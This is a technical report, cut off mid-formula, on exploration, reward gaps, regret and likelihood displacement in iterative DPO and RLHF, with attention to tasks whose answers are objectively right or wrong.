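# Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback When One Answer Is Objectively Correct

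## Learning from comparisons and the iterative DPO loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good examples. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a smaller model trained to reproduce people's choices.

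Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to score answers consistently but can usually say which of two they prefer. Much of the method was developed for summaries and chat, where sensible judges disagree. Mathematics is a less natural fit because hardly anyone disagrees about which answer is right.

Take the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The only correct final answer is 24. Suppose a model can give three responses:

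- A factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 and ends with 24.
- B gives 24 with no working.
- C ends with 20.

### Hidden reward and the size of a gap

A label that says "A is better than C", with no score attached, is preference feedback. To learn from many such labels, a training method needs some assumption about where they come from. Nearly all of the literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes, and that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

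$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward gap, so adding 100 to the rewards of A, B and C would not change any preference.

Inverting the sigmoid shows that a preference rate $p$ implies a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where log is the natural logarithm. If judges pick A over C 99.99% of the time, the gap is log(0.9999/0.0001) = log 9,999, or about 9.2.

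| Judges prefer the better answer | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 |

Each further nine in the judge's accuracy adds about 2.3 to the reward gap. A judge who had an answer key and never made a mistake would require an infinite gap, which the model does not allow, so theorists cap the gap at the reward range, R_max, the largest gap possible in the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, let rewards run from −R_max/2 to R_max/2, while Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, let them run from 0 to R_max. The two conventions are equivalent because only reward gaps matter.

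Reward gaps also add up under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose judges prefer A to B 99 times in 100, because A shows its working, and B to C 99 times in 100. Each preference corresponds to a gap of about 4.6, so A, B and C can have rewards of 9.2, 4.6 and 0. The model then predicts that A beats C at odds of 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1, or about 99.99% of the time. Real judges may not be this consistent. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) concede that Bradley-Terry may miss much of what drives human preference, but defend it as a useful approximation.

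### From the objective to the DPO loss

In this literature a policy, written π, is simply a language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each answer. The policy at the start of training, usually the SFT model, is the reference policy, π_ref. RLHF looks for a policy with high reward that stays near the reference:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

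The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers across prompts, though the notation omits the average over prompts. The second term penalizes drift from the reference policy π_ref, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different.

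*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model. The reward estimate is reliable only near the answers it was fitted to, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. Writing the penalty inside the average gives

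$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator, next to π_ref. The product π_ref·exp(r/β) does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

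$$\pi^{\star}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π⋆) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the best policy.

The best policy reweights the starting model's probabilities by reward, which multiplies the odds of A against C by exp(9.2/β). If the starting model gives C a hundred times as often as A, the best policy with β = 10 still gives C about forty times as often. With β = 1 it favours A by about 99 to 1, and with β = 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used, it almost never gives C.

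The catch is Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute. The older recipe avoids the sum by fitting a separate reward model to the comparisons and then running a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the sum with algebra. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

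$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y'|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}\Big).$$

What remains is ordinary statistics. Put the model under training, π_θ, in place of π⋆, and choose its parameters θ so that the labels in hand become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, that means minimising

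$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The expression inside σ is the reward gap implied by the model. When training starts, π_θ equals π_ref, so every implied gap is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. A training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implied reward. The weight starts at one half, rises towards one if the model ranks the pair incorrectly, and falls towards zero as the model learns the correct ranking. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

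### One round of iterative DPO

Rafailov and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset of comparisons. If that dataset pairs B with C many times and never contains A, DPO will learn that B beats C, and it will have no evidence at all about A. Iterative DPO keeps the loss and changes where the pairs come from. One round on the divisor question goes like this:

1. Sample. The current model answers the question twice and produces, say, B and C.
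2. Label. The judge marks B as the better answer.
3. Update. The labelled pair joins the dataset, and the model trains on the DPO loss, which raises B relative to C.
4. Repeat. The new model answers again. It writes C less often, and sooner or later it may write A.

The reference policy remains the SFT model throughout this loop, so the penalty always measures drift from the same starting point.

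In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on small batches, updating the model after each one, and called this online DPO. "Iterative DPO" usually means large batches and few rounds. The recipe of Dong and colleagues is typical, and later experiments build on their code. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the current model wrote several answers at two sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes the output more random). A reward model trained on public preference data ranked the answers, and the best and worst formed the pair. In each round, they trained the model on all the pairs collected so far.

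The usual argument for iterating is that a trained model's answers soon differ from those in its old data, and comparisons between answers it no longer writes are of limited help. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, where the ratio of the trained model's probability of an answer to the starting model's averaged more than e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

The measured gains over training on a fixed dataset are large in chat and summarisation. Human raters of Reddit summaries preferred the online DPO model of Guo and colleagues 64% of the time and the offline one 8% of the time, with the rest ties. The comparison is imperfect because the offline model learned from human labels and the online model from a larger language model's labels. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2% after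 SFT, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after iterative DPO. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the same three models scored 74.2%, 79.8% and 80.7%. The maths scores are more relevant to questions with one right answer, and on these the loop added less than one percentage point over offline DPO. However, the training prompts were a general mix, so this is weak evidence about training aimed at maths.

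*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) again finds that the iterative version outperforms the offline one, but reports that it is also more expensive, mainly because it repeatedly generates and labels fresh pairs. How much a method learns from each label therefore matters a good deal.

### Exploration, coverage and regret

In the loop above, answer A appears only if the model happens to write it. This is passive exploration, because the method relies on the model's random sampling to produce anything new. If the current model writes A once in 100 attempts, it will take about 50 pairs on average for A to appear. Active exploration changes the loss or the sampling so that uncertain answers come up more often. One example is an optimism bonus, an extra term that favours models under which untested answers look good.

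How long passive exploration takes depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. If the model writes A once in 10,000 attempts and is sampled twice per round, A will take about 5,000 rounds on that prompt to appear. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that so rarely sampled the full chain of reasoning for an American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problem that training had almost no positive signal. That experiment scored answers directly instead of comparing them, but a judge that compares pairs can't reward an unseen answer either.

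Xie and colleagues distinguish two ways to quantify coverage. The simpler coefficient is the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all answers and all policies that training could produce. If one of those policies always writes A, the ratio in the example reaches 10,000. The other, coverability, replaces π_ref with the best possible data distribution. If A, B and C were the only possible answers, a distribution that gave each a third would keep every ratio at 3 or below. When the first coefficient is large and coverability is small, the problem is hard for the starting model but not inherently hard, and deliberate exploration can help most. Coverage also changes as the model learns. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that convergence depends on the coverage of the model being trained, which may not keep the coverage it inherited from the base model.

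The comparator is the policy that generates the second answer in each pair; papers call it the sampler and write it as π_sam. If the current model generates answer B and the old SFT model generates answer C, the SFT model is the comparator. In plain online DPO, the current model generates both answers. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) uses notation that allows two different sampling policies in every round, and most of the methods in dispute fit that form.

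To rank such methods, theorists count what a learner loses along the way. Reward regret adds up, round by round, the shortfall in hidden reward against the best policy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{r}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y^{\star}) - r(x,y_t)\big],$$

where $y^{\star}$ comes from the best policy and $y_t$ from the policy of round t. A model that always writes B when it could write A adds 4.6 each round. Preference regret adds up the shortfall in win rate against a given comparator:

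$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\pi_{\mathrm{sam}},T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^{\star} \succ y') - P(y_t \succ y')\big], \qquad y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}.$$

If the comparator always writes C, A would win 99.99% of the time and B would win 99%, so the model stuck on B adds only about 0.01 to its preference regret each round. If the comparator writes B, the same model adds 0.49, because A would win 99% of the time and B wins half the time against itself. Preference regret can never exceed 1 a round, while reward regret can reach R_max, and large reward gaps cause problems when one is converted into the other.

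Practitioners care about sample complexity, the number of labelled comparisons needed to come within a set distance ε of the best policy. It follows from regret, because a policy drawn at random from the T rounds has an expected shortfall of regret divided by T. If reward regret grows as 10√T, the shortfall is 10/√T, and reaching ε = 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues measure the shortfall in raw reward, as above, whereas Xie and colleagues measure it in reward minus the KL penalty, so their bounds are comparable only when β is small. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also subtracts the penalty, and treats the whole loop as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a prompt, tries a response, gets feedback on it and moves on to the next prompt.

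Every method discussed so far has a rule, explicit or not, for choosing which two answers the judge compares, and this choice matters when labels are limited. Guo and colleagues draw both answers from the current model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) lists pairing the best answer with the worst among the popular heuristics, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) relays the advice to mix model variants and temperatures for diversity. Xie and colleagues compare answers from the current model with answers from the starting model. Chen and colleagues object that a weak opponent loses too regularly for the comparisons to be informative, so they replace the opponent as training goes on. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests the choice of pairs experimentally by varying the selection rule and the judge while keeping the prompts,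 starting model and labelling budget fixed.

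## Why near-certain preferences teach a learner little

A label reveals hidden reward only through the sigmoid, and the sigmoid is almost flat where one answer is far better than the other. Let $g$ be the true reward gap between two answers and $\hat g$ a learner's estimate of it. For small errors,

$$\sigma(\hat g) - \sigma(g) \approx \sigma'(g)\,(\hat g - g), \qquad \sigma'(g) = \sigma(g)\big(1-\sigma(g)\big),$$

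where σ′(g) is the slope of the sigmoid at the gap. The error in reward is therefore roughly the error in predicted preference divided by that slope.

Chen and colleagues trace the exponential cost in earlier analyses to this division. Those analyses bound a method's regret by its errors about reward, and then bound the reward errors by errors in predicted preferences, because standard statistical inequalities control the latter. The conversion costs a factor of one over the slope, and

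$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(g)} = e^{g} + 2 + e^{-g},$$

which grows exponentially with the gap.

| Reward gap | Better answer wins | 1/slope | Change in win rate if the gap were 1 smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 5 | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | about 10 | 15 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 150 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 | 0.008 points |

The 1/slope column is also roughly the number of labels needed on one pair to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to 1. With $n$ labels, that error is about $\sqrt{1/(n\,\sigma'(g))}$, so reducing it to 1 requires about 10 labels at a gap of 2 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10.

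The division is accurate only for very small errors. At a gap of 10, it would turn a preference error of 0.001 into a reward error of 22, but a win rate that is 0.001 too low actually implies a gap of 6.9, an error of 3.1. A win rate that is 0.001 too high would exceed 100%.

DPO's updates shrink for the same reason. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a gradient step changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to the difference between its true win probability and the one the model implies. If the model implies a reward gap of 8 and the true gap is 10, that difference is about 0.0003.

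Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include the slope in a confidence bound. They assume that reward is a linear function of known features and that reward gaps are at most S. The slope is then at least $e^{-S}/4$, and the width of their confidence interval for a reward gap is inversely proportional to the smallest slope. Their practical algorithm drops this factor and sets the width from the median uncertainty of past comparisons. It measures uncertainty by how well past pairs covered each direction in feature space, so a pair with a near-certain preference counts as much as an evenly matched one.

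A similar principle holds outside language models. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how an observer can infer a person's trade-off between two kinds of mistake from a series of yes-or-no decisions. The inference is easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

### Two good answers and a poor opponent

Suppose a question has three possible answers: a poor one with reward 0, a good one with reward 8 and the best one with reward 10. The starting model nearly always writes the poor one.

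| Pair | Reward gap | How often the better answer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Good against poor | 8 | 1 in about 3,000 |
| Best against poor | 10 | 1 in about 22,000 |
| Best against good | 2 | 12 in 100 |

A learner that compares the good and best answers only with the poor one has to rank them by how often each loses, which is rarely. After 1,000 comparisons of each, there is a 68% chance that neither has lost, which leaves their records identical. Ranking them correctly 88% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip, takes about 6,000 comparisons of each answer with the poor one. A single direct comparison between the good and best answers is also right 88% of the time. The majority result of five direct comparisons is right 98.6% of the time, and matching that indirectly takes about 20,000 comparisons of each answer with the poor one.

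*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) uses the same structure, with rewards of 0, r_max − 2 and r_max, to prove a lower bound for methods that always take the second answer from the starting model.

Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in chat data by running two versions of iterative DPO. The first drew both answers from the current model, and the second drew one from the current model and one from the starting model. After two rounds, the two trained models beat the starting model about equally often (86.95% and 86.83%), but the first had a higher average reward (−3.35 against −4.09). After three rounds, the win rates were 91.24% for the first and 89.44% for the second.

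The average rewards printed for the third round appear to be swapped. The paper's main results list −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO in that round, but the ablation lists it for the version with starting-model answers. If they are swapped, the difference in average reward between the two versions grew from 0.7 to 2.6, while their win rates stayed within two points of each other.

This fits the slope argument, but it isn't evidence that the data needed grows exponentially. If the win rate were 87% on every prompt, the gap would be 1.9 and 1/slope would be about 9, compared with 4 for an evenly matched pair.

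### Answers the model never writes

In the three-answer example, the learner has all three answers but struggles to rank them because of saturation. The good answer and the best answer both beat the poor one so close to 100% of the time that the learner can no longer use those win rates to tell them apart. A learner can also fail through non-discovery, where the best answer never appears in any pair. Choosing better opponents for the answers already found does not fix non-discovery.

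Saturation gets worse as the reward gap to the opponent grows, whereas non-discovery gets worse as the model samples the best answer less often. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail even with only two possible answers, because the starting model hardly ever writes the better one. The failure can last for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, and the exponent does not depend on the reward range.

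A learner can fail to discover the best answer even when the starting model writes it often. In another example from Li and Yan, the best answer has reward 1, two others have reward 0, and the starting model writes each of the three a third of the time. The first two samples both miss the best answer with probability 4/9. The optimism-based method they analyse can then give the best answer an exponentially small probability and keep comparing the other two with each other. Saturation can't explain this failure, because the sigmoid is steep at a gap of 1.

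### A task with only right and wrong answers

*Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, gives "questions with objectively correct answers" as its example of heavily skewed preferences. The simplest such task assigns reward R to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. The following calculation is original to this report and needs only elementary probability.

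Let $p$ be the pass rate, the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Two independent samples then contain one right and one wrong answer with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Pass rate | One right, one wrong | Both wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.001% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 96.0% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 1% | 81% |

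At a pass rate of 2%, about 96% of pairs have two answers with equal reward, and under the Bradley-Terry model either answer in such a pair is equally likely to be preferred. Real judges may instead pick the longer or tidier of two wrong solutions, and training on those labels would make answers longer or tidier but no more correct.

A steep sigmoid doesn't help when both answers are wrong. The gap between them is zero, which is where the slope is greatest and a label is most informative about the gap. But measuring the gap between two wrong answers precisely doesn't help find the right one.

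With R = 10, the judge picks the wrong answer in about one mixed pair in 22,000, so a single label nearly always identifies the correct answer. The learner still can't measure R accurately, but it rarely needs to. With β = 0.1, a learner that estimated R as 5 instead of 10 would multiply the odds of the correct answer by e⁵⁰ instead of e¹⁰⁰. In either case, it would answer correctly almost every time unless the starting model's probability of being right were extremely small. The error matters only if β is large. At β = 10, for example, the two multipliers are 1.6 and 2.7.

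With two reward levels, saturation largely disappears because the learner doesn't have to rank correct answers against each other. A larger R makes the task slightly easier by removing label noise. The main difficulty is waiting for a mixed pair, with one correct answer and one incorrect. At a pass rate of $p$, this takes $1/(2p(1-p))$ pairs on average, or about 26 pairs when $p$ is 2%.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so an average pass rate can hide the problem. If a model always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 50%, but it produces no mixed pairs.

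Sampling more answers per prompt does little to reduce the total number of answers the model has to generate to get a pair with one right and one wrong answer. The chance that $k$ answers include at least one of each is $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the pass rate. For eight answers at a pass rate of 2%, this is 15%. Splitting the same eight answers into four separate pairs gives almost the same chance of at least one mixed pair. Choosing the best and worst of eight does, however, avoid training on many uninformative pairs.

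Saturation returns when correct answers differ in quality. On the divisor question from earlier, a judge may prefer a correct solution with working to a bare "24", while both beat "20" almost every time. That gives three reward levels, and comparisons with "20" will hardly distinguish the top two. A task with an objectively correct answer is therefore in the exponential regime only if at least two of its answers are far better than the usual opponent and still worth telling apart.

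### Certain labels and the DPO loss

When one answer in a pair is correct and the other is incorrect, a judge with an answer key always prefers the correct one. This makes ranking easy, but *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why it causes a problem for the DPO loss. Such consistent labels imply an infinite reward gap between the two answers. The best policy then gives the incorrect answer zero probability for any value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the model near the reference policy.

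Let Δ be the log-ratio margin, the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner against the loser. The implied reward gap is then βΔ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to Δ as −βσ(−βΔ). The factor σ(−βΔ) weights each pair. It starts at one half and falls to 0.007 at an implied gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, so more training on the same label always widens the gap.

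The gap widens more slowly as it grows. If gradient descent acted directly on Δ with a fixed step size, reaching an implied gap of 10 would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. Stopping early can therefore partly limit the gap when β does not, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard precaution.

This can happen even when judges are uncertain. An answer that wins 80% of the time will win three comparisons out of three about half the time, giving an observed preference of 100%. Judges often label each pair only once, which makes every observed preference either 0% or 100%. The effect should be weaker in a language model, because it shares its parameters across many pairs and can't fit each one separately.

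In a small experiment without such sharing, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on three answers, using one label per pair. The labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, the policy always chose the top-ranked answer at every penalty strength they tried.

A learner can still recover the ranking of answers from near-certain preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that a probabilistic preference model can approach deterministic behaviour by scaling up the reward, so it can fit noiseless labels. But the size of the fitted reward gap is then a poor measure of how much better one answer is than another, and in DPO that size determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

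Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the older method, which trains a separate reward model, may be more robust than DPO because in practice the reward model underfits labels that are all 0 or 1. The differences in reward between answers therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Their own remedy starts from a more general objective:

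$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $y$ comes from the policy under training, $y'$ comes from the policy that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)) gives the same best policy as ordinary RLHF and DPO. On that log-odds scale, raising a win rate from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, which can never exceed 1. Its loss on a labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

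$$\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

IPO thus gives the margin a finite target, and a larger β brings that target closer to zero. If the starting model produces two answers equally often and one always wins, the best IPO policy produces the winner 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO's best policy produces it 100% of the time at all three values.

IPO restores control over drift, but it doesn't make lopsided comparisons more informative, because it optimizes a win rate, which also saturates. If the data almost always pair new answers with the poor answer from the earlier example, the good and best answers differ by only 0.0003 in win rate, and IPO would leave their relative odds almost unchanged. The supporting experiments also used only three or four possible answers and no language model.

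### When the preferred answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the drop in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

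They produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

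Their explanation is that a DPO update moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. If the answers are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer. Other answers that lie in that direction then gain probability.

Other experiments show the same pattern on ordinary preference data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model lowered the log-likelihood of preferred answers by 11.9 and that of rejected answers by 26.35. The margin improved by more than 14, even though the probability of the preferred answers fell by a factor of roughly 150,000. The lost probability moved to outputs that were already the most likely, an effect the paper calls squeezing, following Ren and Sutherland. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with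 Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), ten preferred answers tracked during DPO training all fell steadily in probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the drop also occurs on test data.

Some decline is to be expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it is inevitable, based on the fact that a KL divergence can't be negative. For answers drawn from the reference policy,

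$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of answers typical of the starting model. This applies to the preferred answers alone only if they are a representative sample of those answers, and the judge's selection makes them less representative.

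Displacement looks risky in mathematics. Two attempts at the same problem often share most of their text, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few responses are correct, so probability lost by a correct response may well go to a wrong one. It also cites several works in which DPO tended to worsen performance on maths and reasoning. Dong and colleagues, however, found that GSM8K scores rose under both offline and iterative DPO.

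Displacement would also slow discovery. If a model's pass rate on a prompt fell from 2% to 1%, the share of mixed pairs would fall from 3.9% to 2.0%.

Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO, so switching to it does not solve the problem. A common remedy adds a supervised term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses such a term, and the implied reward of preferred answers stayed within 0.08 of zero while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2. However, the paper has no run without the term, so it does not show how much the term contributed to this stability. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got better results by removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations.

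Most of this evidence comes from training on fixed pairs. In an iterative loop, an answer that gains probability is more likely to appear in the next round, where the judge can mark it down if it is wrong. Fresh samples should therefore limit the damage if a correct answer still appears often enough to beat the wrong one.

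## The view that sampling from the current model explores enough

The recipes that popularised iterative DPO rely entirely on passive exploration. Guo and colleagues drew both answers from the latest model, while Dong and colleagues drew several and paired the best with the worst. Neither recipe estimates how uncertain the learner is about any answer.

Theorists at the time used more elaborate sampling. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong and colleagues drew the second answer from an "enhancer", a policy that makes the comparison with the first answer as uncertain as possible. Wu, Shi, Yang and Shen, in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, credit that work with the first provably efficient algorithm for RLHF with a KL penalty. But to test a later method of the same kind, they had to replace its enhancer, which they found required too much computation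 even in a toy problem, with a tournament that picks the best of several samples as the second answer.

Two answers from the same model also tend to be similar in quality, which keeps the comparison on the steep part of the sigmoid. Sampling from the current model is simple in practice because it requires no bonus to tune and no set of plausible reward functions to search. Each round needs only a model, some prompts and a judge.

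### Why the KL penalty keeps good answers in play

Wu and colleagues defend passive exploration with a theorem about an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the policy that would be optimal if that estimate were exactly right.
3. Sample one answer from this policy and one from the reference policy, and ask the judge which is better.

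This is called greedy sampling because the policy uses the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty. The policy still samples answers at random, so it doesn't always give the one with the highest estimated reward.

Minimising the DPO loss performs the first two steps at once if the optimisation is exact and the implied rewards stay within the assumed range. The algorithm is therefore an idealised form of iterative DPO that uses the starting model as the comparator.

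Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty, and they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For an estimated reward $\hat R$, the optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{\eta \hat R}$ and divides by the total, Z(x). The exponential factor lies between 1 and $e^{\eta}$. Z(x) is the average of that factor over the reference policy's answers, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

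$$e^{-\eta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; e^{\eta}.$$

The upper limit means that the starting model already writes every answer the best policy is likely to write. If the best policy writes an answer 30% of the time and η is 1, the starting model writes it at least 11% of the time. The lower limit protects answers from bad luck in early comparisons. However badly an answer does, its probability never falls below a fraction $e^{-\eta}$ of its starting value, which is 37% at η = 1.

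Without the KL penalty, neither limit exists. A greedy learner would always choose the answer with the highest estimated reward, so one unlucky early label could permanently exclude the best answer. Theorists therefore usually add optimism to algorithms for such problems.

### From a bounded ratio to logarithmic regret

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a shorter proof and a sharper bound for the same algorithm. Its argument for Bradley-Terry preferences has four steps.

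The regret in each round, meaning the shortfall in reward minus penalty, is at most η times the average squared error in the estimated reward gap between two answers. The average is over pairs with one answer from the reference policy and one from the policy that is optimal for a blend of the true and estimated rewards.

With the penalty, the learner's loss shrinks with the square of its error. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but the learner believes that one is better by ε. Its policy leans slightly towards that answer, and it loses about ηε²/8. With η = 1, the loss is about 0.00125 for an error of 0.1 and a hundred times smaller for an error of 0.01. Without the penalty, a learner that wrongly ranks two answers loses the whole difference between them, so its loss shrinks only in proportion to its error.

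**The total error on past pairs stays small.** Let $N_{\mathcal R}$ be the number of candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one, $T$ the total number of rounds, and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the current estimate's squared error, averaged over the sampling in each earlier round and then summed across those rounds, is at most $24e^2\log(2N_{\mathcal R}T^3/\delta)$. This limit does not grow with the round number $t$, so the average error per round falls roughly as $1/t$.

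**Old data are relevant to the new policy.** The second step bounds the error on answers from earlier policies, but the first requires a bound on answers from a different policy. The probabilities that any two policies of this form assign to an answer differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$, so the error grows by at most that factor.

**The errors add up slowly.** Summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. For some constant C, the regret after T rounds is therefore at most

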